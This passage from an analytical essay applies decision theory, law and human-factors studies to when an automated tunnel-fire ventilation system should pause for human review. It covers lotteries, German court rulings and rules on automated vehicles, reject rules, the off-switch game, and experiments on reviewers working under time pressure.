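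The tunnel has no option that saves either group for certain, so a lottery would choose between the fan settings. A coin toss would start the fans half of the time. A weighted lottery could give each person one ticket for the setting that is better for them, which would start the fans with a probability of 10 / 16 = 0.625:

| Chance of starting the fans | Upstream survival probability | Downstream survival probability | Expected survivors |
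|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always off) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 12.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 12.48 |
| 0.50 (coin toss) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 12.50 |
| 0.625 (one ticket each) | 0.825 | 0.7125 | 12.525 |
| 1 (always on) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 12.60 |

The coin toss gives the groups an equal chance of getting the setting they want, but not an equal chance of survival. Starting the fans with probability 0.40 would give everyone the same survival probability, 0.78. Supporters of lotteries therefore have to decide which of these chances to equalise. The two are the same when the losers are certain to die and the winners are certain to live.

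The standard objection to the coin toss is that it gives no weight to an additional person. If there were one person on each side, a coin toss would seem fair, but if a second person then joined the upstream side, the odds would still be even. A weighted lottery answers this objection, because her presence would raise the chance of starting the fans from 1/2 to 2/3. But it would still sometimes result in the setting with fewer expected survivors.

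In the tunnel, using a lottery instead of always starting the fans lowers the expected number of survivors only slightly, by 0.1 for a coin toss and 0.075 for a weighted lottery. The loss is much larger when the groups are very unequal in size. With 100 people upstream and six downstream, starting the fans would add 18.2 expected survivors overall. A coin toss would lose 9.1 of these and a weighted lottery about 1.0.

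The fire may already have acted as a lottery. If chance alone determined who was upstream, everyone had the same prospects under a fixed rule, and a second lottery seems unnecessary. The case for a lottery is stronger when people could predict their positions. A villager who is always downstream has a survival probability of 0.60 if the fans always start and 0.75 with a coin toss. The coin toss therefore gives her a real chance of being favored, while the argument from consent relies on an imagined one. However, a lottery would not satisfy someone who thinks the system should not endanger her at all.

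One practical advantage of lotteries is that choosing the fan setting at random would, over many fires, produce the randomised data that tunnel records lack. However, people may object to a safety system that leaves their survival to chance.

### The German aviation-security judgment

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if somebody intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void because the federal parliament had lacked the authority to create it and because, where innocent people were on board, it violated their right to life and their human dignity.

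The Court's reasoning did not depend on the number of people on the ground. In its view, a state that shoots down the aircraft treats the passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. The judges also rejected the argument that shooting it down is justified because the passengers would die soon anyway. They reasoned that the constitution protects each life equally, however short, and that the authorities could seldom be sure that nobody on board would survive. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

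The judges called the idea that passengers accept being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". This does not refute the argument from consent in the tunnel, which is about what people would accept rather than what they have accepted. But it suggests that an operator could not defend its use of the fans in a German court by claiming drivers had agreed to the risk when they entered.

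Uncertainty strengthened the Court's conclusion. A pilots' association had explained that information about a hijacked aircraft is vague at best, even in ideal weather, and a cabin-crew organisation added that the situation on board can change within seconds. In a 2003 case that helped prompt the law, an armed man circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. It took about half an hour to establish that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed peacefully. But the judgment does not imply that better information would make it lawful to shoot down an aircraft with innocent people on board.

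The Court took a different view of aircraft that carry only attackers. Shooting one down can be lawful even if some doubt remains about the attackers' intentions, because they could remove that doubt by turning away or landing. As in the skier case, the permission depends on being sufficiently sure, but the judges did not specify a probability.

It is unclear how far this reasoning would apply to a publicly run tunnel. Shooting down an aircraft kills almost everyone on board, while the fans raise each downstream person's risk of death from 0.10 to 0.40. The judgment concerns deliberate killing and sets no level of risk below which the state may endanger some people to save others. The Court described the passengers as a means to save others, even though their deaths are not what protects the people on the ground, since stopping the aircraft would work just as well if it were empty. It might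 therefore also reject the argument that the fans are acceptable because the deaths downstream are only a side effect. The Court left open whether someone who gave or carried out an order to shoot down the aircraft would be criminally liable.

### German rules for automated vehicles

An expert commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed 20 ethical rules for automated driving (BMVI, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, 2017). The rules put protecting human life above protecting animals and property. If an accident is unavoidable, the system may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offset victims against one another. But the commission added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

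These statements are compatible if the commission distinguished a general rule from a choice between particular victims. For example, a manufacturer might program all its cars to brake in a way that reduces injuries on average, without any car comparing particular people. The tunnel system involves both. Its designer adopts a general rule years before any fire, but the system has to compare six people with ten to apply it. The commission did not say whether this would amount to offsetting victims, or how to treat probabilities of injury.

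The commission doubted that programmers could resolve genuine dilemmas in advance. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts judge this afterwards, considering the circumstances, and the commission thought it difficult to turn such judgements into general instructions for a machine. It also observed that no technology could yet reliably predict the harm from each option. Another rule forbids the people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who are not involved. Everyone in both groups in the tunnel is a road user, so this rule would protect neither group from the other.

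The commission's rules were recommendations. In August 2017 the federal government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, but only some of them appear in the current road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), last amended in May 2026. Section 1e requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority and, if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, must not weight them by personal characteristics. The section omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims. It also does not specify whether the vehicle may take the option that endangers fewer people, or how it should compare a high risk to one person with a low risk to several.

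Counting expected survivors seems consistent with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics, because each life counts the same. It is unclear from the act whether using age to predict survival would count as weighting. In the hospital studies, leaving out age made estimates too optimistic for older patients. Including age can also protect older people. If the six people downstream were elderly and their survival probability with the fans on was 0.45 instead of 0.60, the expected loss would rise from 1.8 to 2.7, and the fans would stay off.

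One provision of the act comes close to a complete ban on endangering people. A driverless vehicle must not carry out a remote supervisor's instruction if the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders. It must instead stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. The provision has no exception for manoeuvres that would save more people than they endanger.

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a regulation last amended in May 2026, sets more detailed requirements. The vehicle has to detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks and choose a suitable manoeuvre. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone. If it can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of other people, it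 may not give those people less protection than the occupants.

This excludes the selfish planner in the simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, which considered only the risk to the car's occupants. A planner could still weight everyone equally or give extra weight to people outside the car. The regulation requires the vehicle to weigh risks but provides no formula, and it does not specify whether risks to several people should be added together or what margin, if any, should apply. Neither text covers tunnel fans.

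## Setting the threshold for a pause

A pause is worthwhile if the information it provides in time to act on would save more people, on average, than would die because of the delay. A designer can calculate both numbers, at least roughly, from the system's existing estimates.

### The value of information

Suppose again that the downstream survival probability with the fans on is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.70, so the net difference in expected survivors is either −0.4 or +0.8. If the system has to choose immediately, it starts the fans and gains an expected 0.2 survivors. If a camera image could reveal the true probability first, the system would start the fans only in the favourable case, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The image would therefore raise the expected number of survivors by 0.2.

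Information is useful only if it can change the choice. If the two possible values were 0.58 and 0.62, the net difference would be either 0.08 or 0.32. The system would start the fans in both cases, so it should not wait for the image.

Usually there is a whole range of possible values. If the error in the net difference follows a normal distribution, the value of full information is

V = σ φ(|μ| / σ) − |μ| Φ(−|μ| / σ)

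where μ is the estimated net difference, σ is the standard deviation of its error, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. "Full information" means knowing the true survival probabilities. It does not include knowing who will die, which remains a matter of chance.

With μ = 0.2 and σ = 1.17 (the value of σ when errors are shared within each group), V is 1.17 × 0.393 − 0.2 × 0.432 = 0.37 survivors. This is more than the net difference of 0.2 because starting the fans has a 43% chance of being the wrong choice, and when it is wrong, an average of 0.86 fewer people survive.

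Suppose each second of waiting lowers everyone's survival probability by one percentage point, whichever fan setting follows, as could happen if the loudspeakers cannot announce which way to walk until the system has chosen. Each second then reduces the expected number of survivors by 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, so full information is worth waiting for only if it arrives within about 0.37 / 0.16 = 2.3 seconds.

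Most information removes only part of the uncertainty, so the designer replaces σ with the standard deviation of the change the information is likely to make to the estimate. If a camera image removes half of the variance, that figure is 1.17 × √0.5 = 0.82. The image is then worth 0.24 survivors, which justifies a wait of at most 1.5 seconds.

The information may also fail to arrive. Suppose an operator can supply full information within two seconds in 80% of fires and otherwise gives no answer. The information then adds an expected 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.30 survivors, but the two-second delay loses 0.32, so the system should not ask.

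### Small differences and large errors

It is tempting to make the system pause whenever the two actions have similar results. But a small difference justifies a pause only if the estimate is also uncertain:

| Estimated net difference | Standard deviation of its error | Value of full information | Longest worthwhile pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 2.3 seconds |
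| 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 3.2 seconds |

In the first row, the error in each group's estimated change is 0.01 instead of 0.10. The estimated probability that the fans save lives overall is then about 96%, and if they don't, using them results in only about 0.05 fewer survivors on average. With an error of 0.20, the last row justifies a longer pause than the tunnel example, even though the estimated difference is five times as large.

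Having more people at risk increases both the benefit of full information and the loss from waiting. With 100 people upstream and 60 downstream, the estimated net difference is 2.0 survivors, and full information would increase the expected number of survivors by 3.7. Each second of waiting would reduce it by 1.6, so the longest worthwhile pause is still 2.3 seconds. A rule that paused only for differences below 0.5 would not pause here, although the system is just as unsure which action is better.

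### Fixed tie bands

Allocation rules often treat close scores as equal. New York's ventilator guideline, for instance, sorts patients into broad categories and uses random selection within each one. A tunnel designer could similarly treat any net difference between −0.5 and +0.5 as a tie that triggers a pause.

An inspector could easily check such a rule, but its width would suit only one combination of error and delay. If the standard deviation is 1.17, full information justifies a one-second pause when the net difference is between about −0.84 and +0.84. For a two-second pause, the range shrinks to between −0.33 and +0.33. A three-second pause is not justified even for an exact tie, because the information saves at most 0.47 survivors on average and the delay loses 0.48. With a standard deviation of 0.12, even a one-second pause is too long.

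A fixed band also doesn't account for whether a reviewer will answer quickly or correctly, so it may trigger a pause when nobody can help.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow studied a similar problem in two papers on automatic recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. A machine that reads printed characters can either name a character or decline and leave it to someone else. Under Chow's rule, the machine declines when the probability of its most likely answer is below a set threshold.

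If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the machine should decline when the probability of one of two answers is between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for declining, where the machine answers only if one answer has a probability above 80%. With shared errors, the tunnel system estimates a 57% probability that the fans save lives overall, so it would pause at that penalty.

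The designer can calculate c by dividing the survivors lost during a pause by the average loss from a wrong choice. For a one-second pause, c is 0.16 / 0.86 = 0.19. The 43% chance of being wrong is much higher, so the pause is worthwhile. At 2.3 seconds, c reaches 0.43 and the pause breaks even, which matches the earlier calculation. The value of c has to change from fire to fire, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows this.

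Chow's rule has no separate terms for the reviewer's accuracy and speed, so c must include the harm from both mistakes and delay. The figure of 0.19 covers only the delay, so it applies only if the reviewer is always right.

The rule also depends on the machine's probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if these probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain significant errors. The tunnel's 57% is based on an assumed error of 0.10.

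Some errors in the probability do not affect the decision. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* that a confidence level needs to be well calibrated only near the threshold for action. With c at 0.19, that threshold is 81%. The system would pause at either 57% or 70%, but confusing 75% with 85% would change its decision.

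### Wald's sequential test

Chow's machine decides once whether to decline. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for deciding after every observation whether to collect another. The test divides the probability of the observations under one hypothesis by their probability under another, and stops when this ratio is high enough or low enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

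Suppose the tunnel system must determine whether the downstream survival probability with the fans on is 0.50 or 0.70. It receives ten readings per second, each correct 70% of the time. Each reading multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio between the two values by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. For an error rate of about 5%, the ratio has to reach 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so one value must lead by four readings.

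| Lead required | Average number of readings | Value of the information | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Stopping at a lead of three saves more people, even though the system then picks the wrong value 7% of the time. In an emergency, the designer should base the stopping point on the harm that delay causes, not on the 5% error rate conventional in research.

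The test doesn't include a reviewer, but it could treat an operator's answer as another reading with a known error rate and response time. It also assumes that errors in different readings are independent. If ten smoke detectors all miss the same poisonous gas, their agreement will make the system stop taking readings too early and with too much confidence.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

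If the person allows every helpful action and blocks every harmful one, the robot never does worse by waiting. When its uncertainty is normally distributed, the advantage of waiting over the better of its other two options is

W = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

where π is the probability that the person allows the action, given its true value, π′ is the slope of π, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. For a perfect reviewer, π jumps from 0 to 1 when the true value crosses zero. The average slope is then φ(μ/σ) / σ and P(C) is Φ(−|μ|/σ), so W equals the value of full information, V.

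The researchers also considered a reviewer who makes more mistakes when the stakes are small. Their extreme example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. In the tunnel case, suppose the operator independently estimates the net difference, with the same standard deviation of error as the system (1.17), and allows the fans to start if that estimate is positive. The operator's decision then adds 0.24 expected survivors instead of 0.37, enough to justify a pause of 1.5 seconds. An operator who answered at random would reduce expected survivors by 0.1 even without any delay.

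The original game has no penalty for waiting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a penalty for communication and found that a machine with no uncertainty should never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person. A tunnel system that stored the net difference of 0.2 without its error would have the same problem, because it would calculate the value of any further information as zero.

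Exaggerating the uncertainty is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Making it less certain than that increased its incentive to wait but reduced the benefit to the person, particularly when it had many actions to choose from.

One model in Benavoli and colleagues' study includes a tie band, meaning that the person cannot choose between two options whose values differ by less than some limit. If the machine already knows the person's preferences exactly, asking them about two options that close can only make the decision worse. The same may be true of asking a tunnel operator who can see only the system's own figures of 12.4 and 12.6.

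In both studies, the person has information the machine lacks, because the question is what that person wants. A tunnel operator knows no more than anyone else about how many people the smoke will kill, so a review is useful only if the operator has another source of information, such as a camera or a phone call from someone in the tunnel.

### Learning to defer

Designers can also use past cases to estimate when a reviewer is likely to do better than the machine, an approach known as learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) criticises an earlier method for failing to adapt to the particular expert. A system that adapts may keep a difficult case if the expert also finds it difficult, and hand over an easier one that the expert handles especially well.

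*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a model to predict whether a given expert will be right about a given case. The method needs only one expert's answer for each past case, and can learn from the whole team's answers when each person has given only a few. It also accounts for workload limits, which would matter in a control room where one operator watches several tunnels.

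The accuracy a reviewer needs depends heavily on speed. If the chance of a mistake is the same for every fire, whatever the size of the true net difference, these are the minimum accuracies that make it worth asking about the tunnel:

| Time to answer | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 61% |
| 1 second | 78% |
| 2 seconds | 94% |

The system is right 57% of the time. To justify a pause, even a reviewer who answers immediately has to be right slightly more often than that. The reviewer is as likely to be wrong about a large difference as about a small one, so the reviewer's mistakes do slightly more harm on average than the system's.

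Learning to defer estimates operators' accuracy instead of assuming it, but the estimate requires past cases in which somebody knows the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for past tunnel fires, because each fire shows the outcome of only one fan setting. A designer could measure operators' accuracy in simulated fires, but which answers count as right would then depend on the simulation.

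The methods make different assumptions about the reviewer:

| Method | Reason to pause | Reviewer's accuracy | Reviewer's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tie band | The estimates are close | No assumption | No assumption |
| Chow's rule | An error is too likely | Included in the cost of declining | Included in the cost of declining |
| Wald's test | The evidence is not yet strong enough | No reviewer; each reading has a known error rate | Each reading takes time |
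| Off-switch game | The person may correct the machine | Perfect, or worse when little is at stake | Immediate |
| Learning to defer | The reviewer is likely to do better | Estimated from past cases | Ignored unless the designer adds a cost |

### Human review under time pressure

Recent experiments suggest that people seldom meet these standards within a few seconds. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians trained to treat serious injuries. They listened to reports on 12 simulated patients and decided whether each one needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The reports lasted about 90 seconds, and a countdown gave the clinicians 30 seconds more. The analysis covers 816 decisions, 510 of them on deliberately borderline cases.

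Without AI support, the clinicians answered correctly about 55% of the time. When a simulated AI system summarised the information and then recommended a treatment, accuracy rose to 64–68%, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The odds of a correct answer were 5.8 times as high for clear cases as for borderline ones. A system that asks for help only when its estimates are close would therefore ask in the cases where people are least reliable.

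Time ran out in only eight of the 816 decisions. More often, the problem was that participants answered and moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared, which happened in 134 of the 408 decisions for which one was due. All participants were under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done with more time.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, made that comparison with 28 pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI support, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

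The countdown also increased participants' average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). In about 7% of assessments, with or without the countdown, a wrong AI estimate led a participant to abandon a correct judgement about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. The average error in these cases was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, but each figure comes from only 19 assessments.

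A review is less informative when the reviewer relies more on the system's recommendation. If a tunnel operator sees a recommendation to start the fans and shifts their view halfway towards it, their answer will partly repeat any error in it. Asking for the operator's view before showing the recommendation would avoid this but might take longer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. The participants were not experts in the task.

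People can also rely on a machine too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), one group of participants followed AI advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other. They rejected recommendations they knew were 85% accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. An operator who expects an inquiry after a fire may also worry about how a decision will look.

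Evidence from real emergencies is scarce. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) studied people who, under no direct time pressure, checked an AI system's grading of tests, and it warns that areas with real-time interventions, such as aviation, are different. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reported that under time pressure they put finishing a task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. The study also cautions that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

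A tunnel operator could measure the quality of reviews in drills. For systems that hand control to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long the person takes to acknowledge the request and to gain competent control, and what happens in the meantime. It also suggests testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm. If a reviewer takes two seconds to respond to an alarm and eight more to understand the situation, the ten-second delay reduces the expected number of survivors by 1.6, more than four times the value of full information. In the tunnel example, automatically checking a camera image is therefore a much better use of a pause than asking somebody who was not already watching.

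### Objectives that give no verdict

There can be uncertainty about which outcome is better, as well as about how many people would survive. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should sometimes neither rank one outcome above another nor treat the two as equal.

Eckersley's argument starts from philosophers' proofs that some sets of plausible principles for comparing populations contradict one another. One principle might require outcome A to be better than B, another B to be better than C, and a third C to be better than A. Any complete ranking violates at least one of them. Eckersley instead proposes a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided, and he proves that at least two comparisons must be left undecided to avoid such a cycle without violating a principle.

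He also considers a system that gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one principle then has at least a 1/n chance of being violated, whatever probabilities the system gives. With three comparisons, that chance is at least one third.

The proofs Eckersley discusses concern populations that differ in size or wellbeing, but the tunnel contains the same 16 people under either fan setting, so the proofs do not show that the choice has no answer. Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever a system has several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. Saving the most people, endangering nobody and sharing risk equally could be such objectives.

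One of his suggested rules is to take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. With only two actions, this is equivalent to Chow's rule. If the required margin is 20 percentage points, the system acts when one action has at least a 60% probability of being best. The tunnel system's margin is 57% − 43% = 14 points, so it would ask for supervision.

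Moral uncertainty is a poor reason to pause during a fire, however. A camera cannot show whether it is permissible to endanger six people to save ten. Philosophers have debated such questions for decades, and an operator is unlikely to settle this one in two seconds. Eckersley's argument is a better reason to put the question to people before the system goes into service. If they cannot agree, the designer still has to specify what the fans do, because an objective that doesn't select an action leaves the fans at their default setting.

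### Who gains from a pause

A pause protects one group better than the other, even though the system has not yet chosen between them, because the fans stay at their default setting. It favours the people downstream if the fans are off and the people upstream if the fans are already running. The escape delay on a crewed rocket likewise helps the astronauts at the expense of people on the ground.

The calculation so far does not show this effect because it treats delay as harmful to everyone under both settings. Suppose instead that nobody is waiting for instructions and the fans are off. Pausing and then leaving the fans off has the same result as never pausing. Delay matters only if the fans eventually start, because the upstream group has then spent longer in the smoke. If each second of delay lowers the survival probability of each of the ten people upstream by 1.6 percentage points, the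 expected loss is still 0.16 survivors per second, but only in fires where the fans start.

On this assumption, full information is worth a wait of up to 5.5 seconds instead of 2.3. At that limit, the pause changes who survives without changing the total:

| Decision | Expected survivors upstream | Expected survivors downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the fans immediately | 9.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
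| Decide immediately with full information | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Decide after 5.5 seconds with full information | 7.6 | 5.0 | 12.6 |

The pause lowers the expected number of survivors in the upstream group by about 1.4 and raises it in the downstream group by about the same amount. Some of this shift would happen even if the information arrived immediately, because the information would sometimes show that the fans should stay off. The rest is due to the delay, which makes starting the fans less useful and therefore less common.

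If the best estimate favours the default and nothing else depends on the decision, the system loses nothing by pausing, because it can leave the fans as they are and keep checking. The threshold for a pause then matters only when the best estimate favours a change.

Anyone who thinks this bias towards the default is appropriate should argue for a margin, which makes the extra weight explicit. A long pause has a similar effect, but the weight it gives each group depends on how quickly the smoke spreads.

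### How a margin changes the threshold

Because a margin multiplies the expected loss, it changes both the estimated difference and its error, and with them the value of information. If every second again costs 0.16 survivors under either setting, the results for the tunnel are as follows:

| Margin | Gain minus weighted loss | Value of full information | Longest worthwhile pause |
|---|---|---|---|
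| 1 | 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 0.37 | 2.3 seconds |
| 1.11 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 | 0.48 | 3.0 seconds |
| 1.5 | 2.0 − 2.7 = −0.7 | 0.26 | 1.6 seconds |
| 5 | 2.0 − 9.0 = −7.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 seconds |

The value of information is measured in weighted survivors, with each expected death downstream multiplied by the margin. A pause is most useful when the margin is close to 1.11, the estimated ratio of gain to loss. At a margin of 5, the fans will almost certainly stay off whatever the system learns, so there is little point in checking.

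Engineers can estimate the error and the harm from delay, and drills can show how quickly and accurately operators respond. Choosing the margin is a moral decision that should belong to the public authority responsible for the tunnel. The manufacturer is poorly placed to make that decision because it may escape some of the blame if its system does nothing. Once the authority has chosen a margin, the longest worthwhile pause can be calculated from it and the other figures.

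### When time runs out

The system also needs a rule for a pause that ends without an answer. Eckersley lists several options for a system that cannot decide, including doing nothing, choosing at random and searching harder for a better action, but considers none of them ideal. By the end of a pause in the tunnel, the system can no longer search harder, so it must act on its best estimate, follow the default or choose at random.

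If the delay has harmed everyone equally under both settings, the net difference is still 0.2 expected survivors. Following the best estimate means starting the fans. Reverting to the default would lose 0.2 expected survivors, and tossing a coin would lose 0.1. An authority that wants to favour the default should already have included that preference in the margin, so applying it again when the pause expires would count it twice. A pause does not strengthen the arguments for a lottery.

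The best estimate may have changed, though, so the system should recalculate it. If delay reduces only the benefit of starting the fans, the net difference falls by 0.16 per second and reaches zero after 1.25 seconds. After that, the best estimate favours leaving the fans off, so an operator who says nothing for two seconds has in effect made that choice, perhaps without knowing it.

A missing or late response can be a sign of danger, as missing hospital data can. A camera may have stopped working because the smoke around it is too hot, and an operator may be slow to answer because several alarms are sounding at once. The system should therefore update its estimates when a camera fails or an operator is slow to answer.

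Finally, the wording of the request determines what happens if nobody responds. "Start the fans?" leaves them off until somebody agrees, while "Starting the fans in two seconds unless you cancel" turns them on by default. The countdown that follows a loss of tracking data on a rocket works the second way. For the tunnel, the request should default to the action that the system estimates will be best when the pause ends, so that a distracted or absent operator does not reverse the decision by accident.
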